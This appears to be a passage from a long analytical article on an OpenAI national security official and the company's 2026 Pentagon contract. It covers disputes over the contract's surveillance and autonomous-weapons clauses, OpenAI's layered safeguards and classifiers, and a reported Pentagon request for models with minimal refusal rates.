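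That hope is relevant to nuclear policy, but it does not answer Belcher's question. A single game shows little about how often something happens, and Mulligan did not say what part AI had played in it. Published experiments of the kind Belcher described had included OpenAI's GPT-4. Surprisingly, the head of the company's national security work had not come across them.

Mulligan also gave different accounts of what worried her most. She told the Aspen audience that when people asked her about the biggest risk from AI, as they often did, her answer was "always the same", which was carrying on as before. When the question came up at Oxford three months later, she named mass surveillance, the removal of humans from decision-making, and weapon development. In the UCLA interview, she said she was kept up at night by the number of skeptics who saw no need to change how they worked. The answers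 are compatible, since a government can be too slow to use AI in its hospitals and too quick to use it for surveillance. But at Aspen, where the audience included many of the people who would decide on military uses, she described delay as the greater danger.

At Aspen, Mulligan raised two of the Oxford dangers, mass surveillance and taking humans out of critical decisions, as things that frightened the public. She said OpenAI was not "in the business of doing" either "right now". She said she did not know what the future would hold, and thought the company would need to "stress test" its policy lines as its models became more capable. Seven months later, OpenAI presented limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions as fixed terms of its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

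## The February 2026 Pentagon agreement and the dispute over her assurances

The February 2026 agreement followed failed talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that the Pentagon's contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an article by a specialist in procurement law. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop those limits.

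Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to an agreement. According to press accounts gathered by Understanding AI, the Pentagon agreed to remove phrases such as "as appropriate" from its pledges, but still wanted to use Anthropic's AI on bulk data about Americans, including their locations, card payments and web searches. Emil Michael, who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's wording would have stopped staff from even searching LinkedIn.

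On Friday, February 27, Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that can keep other government contractors from using its technology. A few hours later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal with the Pentagon. Michael had called him on Wednesday, and they had a rough framework within a day. Altman said the Pentagon had accepted much the same limits it had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

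### Mulligan's part

Understanding AI calls Mulligan a key figure in OpenAI's talks with the Pentagon, but no public account shows which terms she proposed or gave up. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, spoke at a staff meeting on the Friday afternoon, before the announcement. Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack, the layers of technical, policy and human controls between a model and its use. If a model refused a task, he said, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply.

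Either Mulligan or Baker (the source did not specify which) told the meeting that Anthropic's relations with the Pentagon had broken down because Amodei had offended its leaders, partly with his blog posts. Altman gave a different reason in public. According to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, he thought Anthropic had cared more about specific prohibitions in the contract than about citing applicable laws. If Altman was right, the two companies' limits differed in substance even though they sounded similar.

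Many employees were uneasy. Before the announcement, 96 of them had signed a letter asking the company to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo*. On Saturday night, Altman took questions from the public on X and brought in Mulligan to help. Her answers and a few posts over the following days became the most closely examined statements of her career.

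### Which law applies

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published that Saturday, quoted two paragraphs of the contract. The paragraphs let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and set limits, mostly by naming existing laws and policies. Intelligence work has to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, and with several surveillance laws and orders. The Pentagon may not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". The system also may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

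Mulligan said OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful uses" language but made the Pentagon name the laws that constrained it. She argued that writing those laws into the contract protected against unforeseeable changes to them. In another post, she said "applicable law" meant "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed."

Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed in part, pointing out that the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it likes and that the published text did not oblige it to keep its current policy on autonomous weapons. But he thought the contract seemed to tie the Pentagon to existing interpretations of surveillance law, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* was more skeptical, saying contract law does not usually work as Mulligan described, whatever the parties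 intended.

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It gives the date of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but does not tie the contract to the surveillance laws as they stood in 2026. Mulligan's reading may rest on a clause that OpenAI has not published, or only on what the negotiators meant.

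Freezing the law also helps only where the law is strict. As Understanding AI noted, the weapons directive requires testing but does not ban fully autonomous weapons, so the weapons clause rules out little by itself.

### Commercially available data

The most damaging exchange was about commercially available data, meaning personal data such as phone locations and browsing records that anyone can buy from companies. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine millions of them into detailed accounts of people's lives. Someone asked Mulligan whether the contract would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze such data at scale. She replied, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this."

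The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had already bought databases of Americans' smartphone locations without a warrant. In 2018 the Supreme Court had ruled that the government needs a warrant to get a person's location records from a phone company. The DIA took the view, in an internal memo quoted by Understanding AI, that the ruling did not cover data for sale. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* cited a declassified 2022 report on the collection of commercially available data by the government, including the Pentagon. The report was by ODNI, the office where Mulligan began her federal career.

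Senator Ron Wyden, who had exposed several of these programs, told The Intercept that the Pentagon had bought and analyzed vast amounts of Americans' data for years. He said anyone who denied it "simply doesn't know what they're talking about."

Mulligan gave a more careful answer in the same session. "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets," she said, but she added that the contract made a ban on mass domestic surveillance a binding condition. She also wrote that "nothing in U.S. law allows the Department of War to conduct domestic surveillance". Her first answer may have meant only that the Pentagon could not lawfully use purchased data for mass surveillance, but she had been asked something else, and the DIA's lawyers had approved the purchases. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said in *OpenAI’s Pentagon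 deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) that no law prevents the government from buying such data and having AI analyze it, even if the result amounts to mass surveillance.

### The March amendment

On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to the contract. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the Pentagon accepts that this rules out deliberate tracking or monitoring, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information."

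The change closed a gap in the first version, which had named only "private information" and would have left out data such as phone locations and browsing records, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026). OpenAI said it had added the language to make its principles as clear as possible. But if Mulligan had been right that the Pentagon could not lawfully analyze such data, the new language would have been much less necessary. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reported that Altman conceded that rushing the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

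Critics then questioned the qualifiers. Tillipman argued that "intentionally" could limit the ban to cases where monitoring Americans is the purpose of a task. If an analyst asked a model to trace a foreign network through purchased phone records and the results included hundreds of Americans, the Pentagon could call their inclusion incidental. The Intercept compared the word to the "wittingly" in James Clapper's 2013 denial.

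The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" may simply stress that the ban agrees with the law, or it may limit the ban to what the law already forbids. Tillipman favored the second reading because the whole contract leaves interpretation to the Pentagon. The sentence about purchased data is evidence against her view. Current law does not forbid the purchases, so under her reading the sentence would have almost no effect.

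Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as "surveillance" if a model compiled files on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. The contract text OpenAI has published does not define the word. Carson co-founded Public First, a political group that lobbies for AI safety rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic. The Intercept, which quoted him, is suing OpenAI over copyright. These interests are reasons for caution about the harsher judgments of OpenAI's motives, but they do not weaken the documents on data purchases.

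### Layered safeguards

Mulligan's best argument was about safeguards beyond the contract's wording. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," she wrote. She said Anthropic had relied on them because its models for classified work ran with reduced safeguards or none. OpenAI, she said, would instead use a safety stack, limit where its models run, and involve AI experts in important uses. She thought this gave the deal more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check that comparison without seeing both contracts.

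OpenAI's statement said the models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. The company would run and update classifiers, programs that screen users' questions and models' answers, to check for itself whether anyone had crossed its red lines. Engineers with security clearances would work alongside the government, and safety researchers would also be involved. OpenAI would not supply models without safety training.

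Tillipman criticized the contract but granted that such controls might be its most meaningful protection. A classifier can block misuse, while a company can sue or cancel a contract only after the misuse has happened. But she asked which would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that "all lawful purposes" allowed. Hegseth's January order had called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". At a staff meeting in the first week of March, Altman told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said he hoped, but did not guarantee, that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to accept the controls "even if our safety stack annoys them".

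Understanding AI raised two practical problems. A surveillance program would naturally split its work among many copies of a model, and each copy might have too little information to identify the program. OpenAI's engineers might notice, but exposing a classified program would mean risking their careers and possibly prosecution. They could still complain inside the company or the Pentagon, and OpenAI could withdraw its models, but a few engineers would have trouble overseeing a department with more than two million service members and almost 800,000 civilian employees.

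### Intelligence agencies and the missing text

Another of Mulligan's assurances became public through Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that she had told him the contract did not cover Title 50 work by the intelligence agencies. Title 10 of the US Code, the collection of federal laws, generally governs the military, while Title 50 governs intelligence gathering and covert action, including most of what the CIA and the NSA do.

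The assurance would exclude much of the work that worried critics. But the boundary between Title 10 and Title 50 work is unclear, and the DIA does both. Jain told Nolan that excluding Title 50 work would narrow the contract's scope but "doesn't solve the problem", since an agency working under Title 10 could still analyze purchased data.

When it announced the amendment, OpenAI said the Pentagon had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This commitment does not appear in the two sentences of new contract language. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who, like Mulligan, once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Intercept that it belonged in the contract, not in a post on X. Carson did not believe the contract contained the commitment, because it would deprive the Pentagon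 of AI for urgent intelligence analysis during its war with Iran.

Despite the exclusion, Mulligan was open to working with the NSA. On Saturday she had said a contract with the agency would have needed different provisions. On Tuesday, March 3, she wrote that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place", without describing them.

By then she was also under pressure to publish more of the contract. She had first promised critics a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms. On Tuesday she told one of them, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." OpenAI had already published the additional clauses and a long Q&A, and it said government rules prevented it from releasing the whole contract because the system was classified. That explains why the full text stayed secret, but it is not obvious why OpenAI could not publish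 an unclassified sentence about the NSA.

The same day, UCLA School of Law published an interview in which she said her courses there had taught her that "rules don’t just constrain power, they legitimize it." Rules legitimize power less easily when the public cannot read them.

### The case for the agreement

OpenAI's broader defense was that the military needs strong AI because its adversaries are adopting it, and that a responsible company should provide that AI with safeguards. OpenAI also said it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. It asked the government to offer the same terms to every company and opposed the action against Anthropic. Altman added that elected officials answer to voters, and that it would be frightening for AI companies to act as though they had more power than the government.

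Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, gave his personal view in the Windows on Theory essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He would have preferred that OpenAI avoid work on weapons and spying, but he thought people were parsing the contract too closely and that its main value was a shared understanding of what the models would not do. He argued that the real test would be the safeguards, which did not have to be perfect because mass surveillance is by nature large and so offers many chances to catch it.

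Barak was glad that OpenAI would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies for now, and he named both the NSA and the DIA. That would answer much of Jain's objection if the exclusion is binding. Barak said OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any change. He also hoped the publicity would lead AI companies to measure and report the risk of mass surveillance as they do the risk of bioweapons.

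On weapons, he conceded more than Mulligan had. He wrote that nobody was likely to steer a killer drone with a large model in the cloud, partly because such drones need to work when an enemy jams their communications. The cloud-only rule therefore prevents something that was already unlikely. The published clauses do not forbid using OpenAI's models to help people choose targets, which he thought was more likely to happen eventually. He wanted very extensive testing before it did.

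Some colleagues were not persuaded. Leo Gao, who works on AI alignment at OpenAI, called the contract's extra restrictions "window dressing". Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of robotics, resigned in March over the deal, which she said lacked defined guardrails, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal*.

### New principles and a disputed clause

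In July OpenAI published a set of national security principles, which it announced in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, 2026). David Kris, who led the National Security Division before Mulligan worked there, helped run the process and gave the company independent advice. OpenAI now said it supported legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, including domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also restated its red lines as contractual restrictions, among them "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause is narrower because it applies only where existing rules require human control.

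In August OpenAI started a program, described in its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to help oversight bodies understand how governments use AI for national security. The same month a federal judge overturned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

In September, a version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit raised a new difficulty for Mulligan's argument about safeguards. It expanded the 2025 prototype contract and called for "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that a separate document showed OpenAI agreeing to this version on February 6, three weeks before Altman announced the classified deal.

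An OpenAI spokesperson denied it, saying that the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, that the company had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said the document was not final. The Pentagon said no active contract with OpenAI included the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the released files was marked as a draft. The version signed on February 27 still has the section on mission models, but its text is blacked out.

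The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refused requests, but not that OpenAI accepted the clause. A model that rarely refuses is not necessarily unsafe, because an ordinary chatbot may refuse to answer legitimate military questions. But refusals were part of the protection OpenAI had promised, and Mulligan had criticized Anthropic for supplying the military with models that had fewer safeguards.

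### Colleagues and present post

OpenAI has since spread its national security work among more people. Baker was still head of national security policy in September, according to a notice for *Daybreak* (2026), an OpenAI cybersecurity event. In April, she told a conference that no large language model was foolproof, Nextgov reported.

Sarah Yager became OpenAI's first human rights and responsible deployment lead in June. The company had approached her shortly after the Pentagon deal, and she took the job after worrying that it might be a branding exercise, according to *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026). She has brought in outside experts to test how the models handle the laws of war. Asked what keeps her up at night, she said in October that it was what the military might do with AI in targeting. Mulligan had earlier answered the same question by naming AI's skeptics.

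Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, is OpenAI's lead for national security strategic initiatives. Broadband Breakfast's headline, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives her a larger role than the article does, which does not say that she sets the limits.

In November OpenAI also hired Dan Driscoll as senior counselor for national security modernization, two months after he resigned as Army secretary. The company said he will advise allied governments and its own teams. In *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026), Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, said the appointment could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. Mulligan had been chief of staff to Driscoll's predecessor, Christine Wormuth.

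The latest dated source for Mulligan's job is NITAAC's *WashingtonExec Mixer with Special Guest* (2026), a notice for a talk in Virginia on May 28, 2026. It lists her as head of national security partnerships at OpenAI for Government. The National Security Institute's *AI on the Battlefield*, an undated page for a panel on military AI, gives the same title. It is unclear whether she still held the job in early December 2026.
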